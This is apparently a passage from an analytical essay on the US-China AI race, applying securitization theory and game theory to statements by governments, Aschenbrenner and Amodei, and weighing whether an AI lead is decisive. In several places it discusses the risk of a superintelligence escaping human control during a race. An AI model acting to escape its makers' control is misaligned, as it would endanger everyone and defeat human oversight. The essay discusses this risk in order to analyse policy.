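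Putin made the remark after his opening speech, which the Kremlin published separately. In that speech, as translated in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he told the children to do better than Russia's competitors, and added, "I am not talking about enemies of every stripe." He said that Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty, but he asked the children to choose a profession early and write essays about the Russia of the 2040s and 2050s. As president, Putin had ample authority to act as a securitizing actor, but here he used it to make a prediction and give careers advice.

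Putin came closer to a securitizing move in November 2023, at an AI conference in Moscow. AP quotes him calling the dominance of foreign AI in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible", because systems trained on Western data reflect Western ethics and norms. According to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023), he warned that some of these systems ignored or canceled Russian language and culture. This time he named both a threat and what it threatened. Even so, he did not say that Russian culture might die out, and he announced only a more ambitious national AI strategy, which is a routine government measure.

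China's government had released its own strategy six weeks before the school lesson. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) as a notice to provincial governments, ministries and other bodies under its control. They had little choice but to accept it, so the cabinet did not need to frighten them into agreeing.

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists the goals in three steps. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The target size of the core industry rises with each step, from 150 billion yuan to 400 billion and then to 1 trillion.

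China's AI development plan mentions national security many times but names no enemy. It describes the country's security situation as complex, calls AI a strategic technology, and calls for civilian laboratories and the armed forces to share research. It admits that China lags behind developed countries in areas including basic theory and high-end chips, and proposes to catch up through tax breaks, worker training and programming lessons in schools. It also welcomes foreign companies to open research centers in China and promises that the country will take an active part in the global governance of AI. The passages on danger deal with lost jobs, privacy and ethics, which they treat as risks to be managed through assessment and early warning.

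This document contains evidence that China wants to lead the world in AI, but no suggestion that second place would be fatal.

### American calls to win

Americans took the Chinese plan as a warning. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and its 15 members delivered their final report in March 2021. The chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they told Congress and the president that they took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. "We must win the AI competition", they wrote, because it was intensifying the wider strategic competition with China. The executive summary of the *Final Report* adds that American technological predominance was under threat for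 the first time since the Second World War.

In one passage, the commission's two chairs tried to put the matter beyond ordinary objections, writing that this was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy or fears of deficit spending". Their language has the urgency of a securitizing move, but the measures they wanted were less dramatic. They asked for $40 billion for research, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, an academy to train technologists for government, and a new White House council on technology. The commission also recommended easier visas for skilled immigrants and tighter export controls, coordinated with allies.

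Congress could debate, amend or refuse nearly all of this. Schmidt and Work compared it with the interstate highways, which a Republican president and a Democratic Congress agreed to pay for in 1956. The commissioners included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, all of which sell computing to the government.

The commission also wanted the United States to keep talking to its rivals. It recommended seeking commitments from Russia and China that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and finding venues to discuss with competitors how AI might make a crisis less stable. The commissioners invoked the future of democracy, but the threat they described was to predominance, which a country can lose and still survive, as Britain did. The report is best read as a call for an emergency effort through normal channels.

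Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) treated leading and surviving as the same thing. In the race to AGI, he wrote, "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and the United States "must win". He was addressing technologists in San Francisco who in his view ignored geopolitics, and a government he expected to wake up to AGI soon. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people. According to Lawfare, when he published the essay in June 2024 he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on its thesis.

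He reasons that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of a year or two, or perhaps only months, would then give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could lastingly dominate all rivals. He thinks it could even destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they were used. If he is right, coming second would be worthless, and a rival could offer the leader hardly anything that would justify a month's delay.

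An early treaty on safety therefore seems "fanciful" to him. He contrasts it with the arms control of the 1980s, when each superpower had thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. In AI, months would matter so much that a government could win everything by secretly breaking an agreement. This is again the commitment problem, but much harder to solve than it was for Nixon and Brezhnev.

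Aschenbrenner does want an eventual deal with China. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he wants Washington to offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He expects China to agree because it will have no better option.

Waiting for a clear lead gets the leader better terms, but it does not create more deals that both sides would prefer to racing. In the earlier illustration, the stake is 1,000 and racing costs each side 10. Suppose that the American chance of winning rises from 50% to 95%. The United States can now expect 940 from the race and China 40, so both will accept any deal that gives the United States between 940 and 960. That range is 20 wide, the same as at even odds. A clear lead could, however, settle disagreement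 about who will win, which is one of Fearon's main reasons why talks fail.

Getting to that point is the dangerous part, because China would see it coming. Under Powell's condition, a state that expects its chances to fall by 45 percentage points will prefer to fight before they fall, unless fighting would destroy more than about 31% of the prize. A war between nuclear powers would surely destroy more than that. Sabotage might destroy less, and Aschenbrenner expects governments to be strongly tempted to disable each other's computing clusters before anyone gains a permanent lead. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that, by his account, could by then disarm it at will.

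The measures he calls for are exceptional. He wants the United States to lock down its AI laboratories within a year or two, keep the largest computing clusters on its own soil, and have the companies work with the military and the intelligence agencies. By 2027 or 2028 he expects a government AGI project, with the leading laboratories merging "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and Congress appropriating trillions. He says his main claim about this project is a forecast rather than a recommendation, but that is hard to reconcile with his statement that it is time to start treating AGI as an existential challenge to national security.

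This has nearly every part of a securitizing move. It lacks the institutional authority that Wæver insisted on, because a former employee writing an essay holds no office. However, someone in office could use his argument.

### An alliance of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a related case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of the essay is about what AI could do for medicine and poverty. In the part on peace and government, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support, until its opponents were isolated enough to prefer the same bargain.

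Daily Maverick's (2024) summary of the essay stresses the military half of the proposal and calls the idea of making the West "stronger and scarier than its enemies" almost convincing. The offer to give outsiders technology in exchange for political support deserves as much attention. It is an ordinary trade that most of the world could accept at once. Only the adversaries would have to wait until they were outmatched, much like China in Aschenbrenner's plan.

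Amodei wanted to protect democracy from autocracies, which he feared would use AI to conquer and repress. He wrote with less urgency than Aschenbrenner and asked for less secrecy. The United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, so the most coercive of his measures extended an existing policy. In his essay he argued for an alliance, using some of the language of securitization.

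Critics see the entente strategy as more hostile than that. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark reports that others in American security and technology circles privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", and he argues that it would harm America's security. Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which asks whether humanity is mature enough for the power it is about to receive. A critic in Current Affairs noted that he still recommended the entente and called his view of international relations "shockingly simplistic". Amodei treats AI both as a danger to the whole species and as a contest between democracies and autocracies, and the two do not obviously call for the same policy.

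### The White House version

The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 has the title *Winning the Race*. Its first sentence reads, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The next explains what dominance would bring: whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards for AI and gain broad economic and military benefits. The authors go on to compare the contest with the space race. (The NSCAI had explicitly rejected that comparison four years earlier.)

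In a quotation at the front of the plan, President Trump calls technological dominance a national security imperative. But the recommendations, mostly addressed to federal agencies, read more like a program for an export industry. The agencies are to cut regulation, speed up permits for data centers, and help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. The plan also includes stricter enforcement of the chip controls against adversaries. The opening passage describes the stakes as markets, standards and military strength, and doesn't mention a threat to anyone's survival.

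Trump still talked about winning in 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he has said the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China. That September, however, he and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, agreed to regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had concentrated on setting up that channel in the meetings before the summit. A government can talk of beating a competitor and still sign agreements with it, as companies often do. Bessent also handles trade with China, which suggests that the administration saw AI as something it could bargain over.

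| Statement | Audience | What is to be protected | From whom | Measure | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, 2017 | Schoolchildren | Russia's sovereignty, in passing | Unnamed competitors | Study and hard work | Prediction |
| State Council, 2017 | Provinces and ministries | National security, among many aims | Nobody named | Industrial policy | Development goal |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Congress and the president | American predominance | Mainly China | Spending, new institutions, export controls | Call for emergency effort |
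| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Technologists and officials | Survival of the free world | China's ruling party and other authoritarians | Locked-down laboratories, a government project | Securitizing move |
| Amodei, 2024 | General readers | Democracy | Autocracies | A coalition, chip restrictions, shared benefits | Case for an alliance |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Federal agencies, companies, allies | American dominance | Mainly China | Deregulation, exports, chip controls | Trade strategy |
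| Trump and Bessent, 2026 | The public and Chinese officials | The American lead | China | Continued competition, talks, an incident channel | Trade strategy with negotiation |

Only one of these seven statements is a full securitizing move, and its speaker had the least power to act on it. The heads of government, who could have ordered exceptional measures, made milder claims or asked for milder measures. This suggests that the slogan about ruling the world is, by itself, poor evidence that a government has put AI beyond bargaining, though seven famous statements are not a fair sample of what officials say, especially in private.

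### What counts as winning

For Aschenbrenner, winning means reaching superintelligence first, with enough of a lead to keep everyone else from catching up. His essay is race rhetoric in the strict sense, because it describes AI as a contest between states in which only one can win and losing is intolerable. The Action Plan uses a different standard, the largest ecosystem, by which a country wins if the rest of the world runs on its chips and models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, applied this standard to China itself in July 2025, when he told CNBC that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted to the American technology stack".

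The two definitions lead to opposite judgments about a single shipment of chips to a Chinese company. If the goal is to reach superintelligence first, the shipment is a loss because it helps the rival catch up, and an official with that goal has little reason to discuss the chips at any price. The same shipment is a gain for an official who wants market share, since it brings in money and ties more programmers to American hardware. That official can ask what China would pay for the chips, and perhaps what else it would offer, such as access to minerals or its own market.

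A market is also easier to divide than first place in a race, and a company that loses customers this year can win them back later. Nobody knows exactly what share amounts to dominance, which helps a leader who has to defend a compromise at home. A president who promised to reach superintelligence first can be proved wrong, but one who promised that the world would use American technology can announce success at a market share of 50% or 80%.

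The change has been partial. American officials still expect military benefits from AI and restrict the best chips, and the same official can argue for exports in one meeting and a ban in the next. The idea of AI as an industry to be built and sold also predates 2025. China had already set targets in yuan, and Putin had offered to share know-how. Room for trade is also different from room for safety agreements, since two countries competing for customers may bargain readily over tariffs and licenses while each has a reason to release its models faster and resist inspection.

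Market share can also become a security issue if customers fear depending on the supplier. In 2023, Putin described something close to a world that runs on American technology as dangerous and inadmissible. China's planners listed high-end chips among their country's weaknesses in 2017, and in 2022 the United States stopped selling China the best ones. After that, the Chinese government may well see an offer of American technology as a supply that Washington can cut off again.

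## Does a lead in AI decide who rules?

An official who wants the world to run on American chips can bargain with China over market share. Officials who think no deal is possible usually rely on a longer argument, and tend to state only its conclusion. Written out, it has five steps:

1. Advanced AI will give the state that controls it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The first state to get such AI will keep the advantage.
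3. The rival state is racing to be first.
4. If the rival wins, our country will not survive.
5. Our country must therefore accept no restraint on its own AI, whatever the rival offers in return.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find much the same assumptions behind calls to race. Few people defend each one separately. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, the debate is usually about whether to race, and the other claims get little attention.

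### What would make a lead decisive

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other areas, large enough to achieve "complete world domination". This is a very high bar. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it still couldn't keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe.

The main reason to think AI could achieve more is that AI can speed up AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems help engineers write better algorithms, design better chips and manufacture more of them, and the improved AI then helps with the next round. If the rounds get shorter, the result is an "intelligence explosion", which could bring the rapid military progress that Aschenbrenner expects. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers,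 more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Part of this loop is already running. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's data that the ability of OpenAI's models to predict text had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Models have been less successful at inventing new methods. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently found. The better model achieved 15% of the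 human method's gain. Newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still fell short.

Hacking is the military use for which a lead of a few months looks most valuable. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, defense officials ask whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". In April 2026 Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview so good at hacking that it gave the model only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. In October Epoch AI also estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. By that measure American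 companies already had the lead imagined in *AI 2027*, and China was neither blind nor defenseless. But the scenario is about much more capable systems, so this shows only that a six-month lead is not enough at the present level.

China also has nuclear weapons. The United States could not dominate China while China could still destroy American cities, so a decisive advantage would require AI that could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down every missile. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's argument that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) adds that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. Experts disagree about whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive abilities available to more people (Perry World House,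 *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025).

Rendall and colleagues reply that humans guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair reason not to rule out the danger, but it is not evidence that a deterrent would fail.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, doubts the military case for another reason. He argues that machines can observe, predict and shoot, but humans still supply the judgment that guides a war, and automated forces will depend on that judgment even more. He also put the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, which looks much less plausible after the progress of 2026, but his argument about judgment doesn't depend on that forecast. Even if he is right about judgment, a state could keep its human commanders and still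 win with far better weapons.

### Invention and diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that how widely a country uses AI matters more than whether it invents the best AI. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that economic leadership has gone to the countries that spread general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, most widely through their economies. Electricity is one example. Spreading such a technology takes decades and requires large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits American manufacturers' wide adoption of machine tools and interchangeable parts.

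Ding and Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to armed forces in 2023. They looked at earlier general-purpose technologies and judged it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report. If military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, a country with a better AI model still has to build those weapons.

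The answer depends mainly on whether AI can speed up its own adoption. Electricity was slow to change factories because people had to redesign the buildings, retrain the workers and find out what worked. If AI systems can do that engineering and teaching, AI could spread much faster than earlier technologies did, and history would be a poor guide. AI systems would still need factories, chips and electricity. Arbel and Tokson expect these to be the real bottlenecks, and think China may have the advantage in some of them. For now, Ding's account seems more convincing for drones and factories. The case for a sudden advantage is stronger for hacking, because an attacker can use new software almost at once.

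### Can the leader stay ahead?

Advocates of racing tend to assume a threshold of capability beyond which whoever reaches it dominates everyone who hasn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the size of the gap may matter more. A state at capability level 30 might dominate a state at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, a state that reached a given level first would still need a large lead to dominate.

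Getting far ahead has been difficult because knowledge about AI spreads quickly. Arbel and Tokson note that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies also copy by distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

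Spies could steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. Even military secrecy may not be enough. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind even if laboratories were as secure as Los Alamos.

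Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where a few producers have stayed ahead that long. But those leads depend on factories and on skills that engineers find hard to write down, whereas a trained AI model is a computer file that can be copied.

AI that improves itself could change this, because a fixed delay matters more when progress is faster. Suppose that a follower is always three months behind and that capability can be measured by a single number. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% more capable than the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth will be so fast, since more computing power has brought diminishing returns, and they expect followers to catch up once their own systems begin to improve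 themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an intelligence explosion would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. So no company had yet turned a lead into a large and lasting gap in the models that customers can use.

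This is weaker evidence about the balance of power. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the full gap is probably larger. An open-weight model also comes without the chips to run it, and a country with ten times the computing power could run ten times as many copies for research or hacking. The delay may not stay short, either. According to oiip's *The Great AI Game*, that depends on an intensifying contest between firms that protect their best models and others that try to replicate them cheaply. If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, American ones could widen the gap by withholding their best models.

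The three-month delay weakens the claim that the leader will keep its advantage, but such a narrow gap may also tempt both sides to take more risks. Hatz describes a 2022 model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

### Is China racing?

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) recounts the episode and traces how technology companies used the fear of China to argue for contracts and against regulation. The companies' motives are a reason to want better evidence for their claims, but don't show that the claims were wrong.

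The Chinese government has aimed to lead the world in AI since its 2017 plan, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the race is real, and his working paper for the Hoover Institution describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson, 2026).

However, a country can try to lead an industry without racing to superintelligence, and China's plans are mostly about industry. The AI+ initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI across many industries, above all to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial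 intelligence". Chinese planners talk about AI much as Ding does. The country's main economic planning agency, for example, has compared it with the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

Their spending is consistent with this. Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Transformer also reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt the American approach altogether and argue that real AGI must be able to act in the physical world. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke found no sign of major state investment in AGI. They concluded that the race to AGI is between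 American companies, which use the specter of Chinese AGI to justify it.

Much of this evidence comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors, one of whom wrote the Transformer article, so the sources are less independent than they look. Public documents would not reveal a secret program. Low spending may also reflect a lack of means, given American chip restrictions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it does not make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power because they have too few chips and too little capital. A laboratory that holds back for that reason might race as soon as it had the chips.

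By the end of 2026, Chinese officials showed signs of taking superintelligence more seriously. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, the planning agency said China would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. A government that comes to believe in an intelligence explosion gains a new reason to race, but so far these statements have been about keeping AI under control. As late as October, Rendall and colleagues judged that China was not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as though it was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

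A country that follows the leader in AI by copying it will slow down when the leader does. This weakens a reply that advocates of racing could make, that China's intentions hardly matter if it is only three months behind, since even a follower would arrive soon afterwards. Arbel and Tokson think that the faster the United States develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have something comparable. If so, an American slowdown would reduce the United States' lead by less than race advocates assume.

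### Losing power and losing survival

Vice President J. D. Vance has warned that if Americans pause AI to work on safety, they could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." That would end the United States as an independent country, but most of the losses a Chinese lead might bring are much smaller. If Chinese companies took over the world market for AI, American companies would lose income and Washington would lose influence over technical standards. If China's armed forces had better AI, the United States might lose a war over Taiwan or decide not to fight one. These would be serious defeats, but Americans would still govern themselves.

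The United States lived with Soviet missiles for decades because it could retaliate. A Chinese lead in AI would threaten American survival only if it took that ability away, so the fear for survival depends on the claim that AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that without a decisive strategic advantage, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror", because the losers may catch up. Evidence against a decisive advantage therefore also weakens the claim that second place is fatal.

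If AI did allow one state to conquer another, the conquered country might not recover. Conquered countries have often recovered in the past, as Poland did in 1918 after 123 years without a state of its own. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would make a tyranny permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, since superintelligence could make coercion and manipulation more effective, but they point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator in the United States.

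Permanent tyranny would be terrible, but the people under it would be alive, whereas they might not survive a superintelligence that escaped everyone's control. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" treated annihilation as the lesser evil. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry that officials will reason the same way about AI and accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" because falling behind seems unacceptable. Anyone who says that a country must race to survive should count both the danger of falling behind and the danger of racing, and the danger of racing may be larger.

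### When restraint is worth buying

Even if AI gives a lasting and decisive advantage, China is racing for it, and a Chinese victory would end the United States, it doesn't follow that the United States should refuse every restraint. It would be foolish to hold back alone, but that isn't a reason to reject an agreement in which China holds back too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use made-up payoffs to show how the choice changes with the assumptions. Only the ranking of the payoffs is meant to be informative.

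| Assumption | Both hold back | Race while the other holds back | Hold back while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is also very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A lead may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

On the race advocates' own view, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both states get only 2 if they both race, but would get 3 if they both held back. So even on these numbers, each has a reason to agree to hold back in return for the other doing the same, provided that it can check that the other is doing so.

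Inspections can work without being perfect. Suppose the payoffs are those for a dangerous race, and inspectors discover a secret program with probability q, early enough for the other state to start racing too. A state that cheats then gets 1 if discovered and 4 if not, which averages 4 − 3q. Keeping the agreement gives it 3, so cheating is the worse choice if the chance of discovery is more than one in three. The exact figure means nothing, because the payoffs are invented. It is harder to discover the program early enough. If a lead of a few months were decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks it might be, inspectors would have very little time.

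The danger of racing also grows with the power of AI. A system that could overcome China's armed forces and nuclear deterrent could presumably overcome its makers too if they lost control of it. People who expect AI to be that powerful should therefore be willing to give up more for restraint. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) makes the more modest point that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country.

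Governments might race anyway. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. That fear would explain a race but not justify it, since both governments would still prefer an agreement to slow down if each could verify it.

Aschenbrenner answers that a lead itself provides safety, because the leader can "cash in" part of it and spend the time on making AI safe. This is a reasonable argument for a country that is years ahead, but one that is three months ahead can gain at most three months for safety work. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the current American government would spend the time that way, since it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

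A deal could allow much more time. In July 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project published a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want superintelligence to be developed over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, with companies in several countries scaling up slowly.

A country can help a rival without a deal. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The Americans had nothing to gain from a rogue Soviet officer launching a missile, just as no country would gain from its rival losing control of a superintelligence. Sharing is harder when the safety technology is complicated. In a study of nuclear safety summarized by Hatz, Ding found that it then takes close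 cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side may expose its secrets.

People who doubt superintelligence can also argue for restraint. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) call the existential risks of AI speculative, but argue that using a supposed arms race to justify relaxing safety standards for military systems could weaken the United States, since adversaries can exploit unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure.

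### How belief in a race could start one

Talk of a race can be dangerous even when there isn't one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of a US-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He worries that the story could become self-fulfilling.

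Arbel and Tokson use what international relations scholars call the security dilemma to explain how two governments can push each other into a race. One government speeds up its AI program because it believes its rival is racing. The rival can't tell that the motive is defensive, so it speeds up too, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right.

The last row of the table gives a simple version of this argument. It is what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which the best reply to a rival who holds back is to hold back, and the best reply to one who races is to race. If a government thinks its rival will race with probability p, holding back is worth 5(1 − p) and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, so it will race if p is above two thirds. Two governments that both want to hold back will therefore race if each is sufficiently convinced that the other will. In the first row, racing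 is the better choice whatever the rival does, so beliefs make no difference. The self-fulfilling argument therefore requires both a false belief about China and a situation in which holding back would be the better choice if each side trusted the other to do it.

There is a little direct evidence, though only one remark, that American rhetoric could weaken the Chinese officials and scientists who would be most willing to slow down. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan for winning the AI race. Transformer reports that one Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

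The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is an older example. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), American experts were convinced that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles and might soon be able to blackmail the world or strike first. In 1961, satellite photographs helped show that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States built about a thousand Minuteman missiles anyway, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union was also building missiles rapidly. American fears contributed to the Soviet buildup, but Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to want more missiles, especially after they had to back down over Cuba in 1962.

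Once two countries are racing, they behave in much the same way whether the contest was real from the start or they created it by believing in it, so the order of events is more informative. If China had pooled its computing power and ordered its laboratories to build superintelligence before American officials began to talk of a race, that would point to a race that already existed. If it did so only after American export controls and declarations, and because of them according to internal documents, that would suggest the Americans had helped to create the race. China's reaction to a verified American slowdown would be even better evidence, because a country racing for its own reasons would continue.

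Observers can also look for conduct that makes sense only in a race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought there was no race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models. Chinese companies were still giving away many of theirs in December 2026. If they suddenly stopped, and the government classified their research and kept their scientists in the country, the claim that China is racing would become much more credible.

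## How far AI has left ordinary politics

A government can begin to treat AI as an emergency whether or not it is in a race. In the United States and China, the results of the three checks (a claim that survival is at stake, acceptance of that claim, and a change of rules) vary from one AI issue to the next and don't fit the pattern the theory predicts. American officials took perhaps their most drastic step of 2026 without publicly claiming that survival was at stake. Much of the strongest rhetoric about China has accompanied routine lobbying over ordinary bills.

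### Threat and risk in American documents

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American statements on AI by government bodies, technical experts and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization", and recorded which codes appeared often and which appeared together. They treated a named enemy and urgent calls for action as signs of the threat grammar, and talk of underlying causes and conventional regulation as signs of the risk grammar.

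The researchers found both grammars in the 25 texts. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 20% of the codings concerned regulation and under 2% concerned militarization. In a report by the NSCAI, the commission that urged Congress to win the AI competition, about 3% concerned regulation and 11% concerned militarization, and the researchers counted 696 references to China. Two texts used neither grammar. One was a 2024 State Department statement with no enemy, no military language and nothing in need of protection.

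Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an agency's mandate largely explains whether it uses the grammar of threat or of risk. The party in power may also matter, though they call the evidence for this inconclusive. Most of the threat-oriented documents date from Donald Trump's first term, and the risk-oriented ones are more common under Biden.

The counts partly reflect the topic each body had to write about. A commission on national security will mention armies and rivals even if its members are not alarmed. In a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, 44% of the codings concerned militarization, but the report was about AI and national security. The researchers also picked the 25 texts themselves, so the study can show that both grammars exist in Washington but not how common each is. None of the government texts they discuss comes from Trump's second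 term.

Official vocabulary has since become grander, which makes word counts even harder to interpret. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Trump administration now prefers to call AI "super intelligence". When the Commerce Department's export office announced a rule on "super intelligence (SI) chips" in November 2026, it meant much the same kind of advanced chips it had restricted for years. A search for superintelligence in documents from 2026 would return many results, most of which make no claim about machines that surpass the best human minds.

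### What "safety" means in three sets of rules

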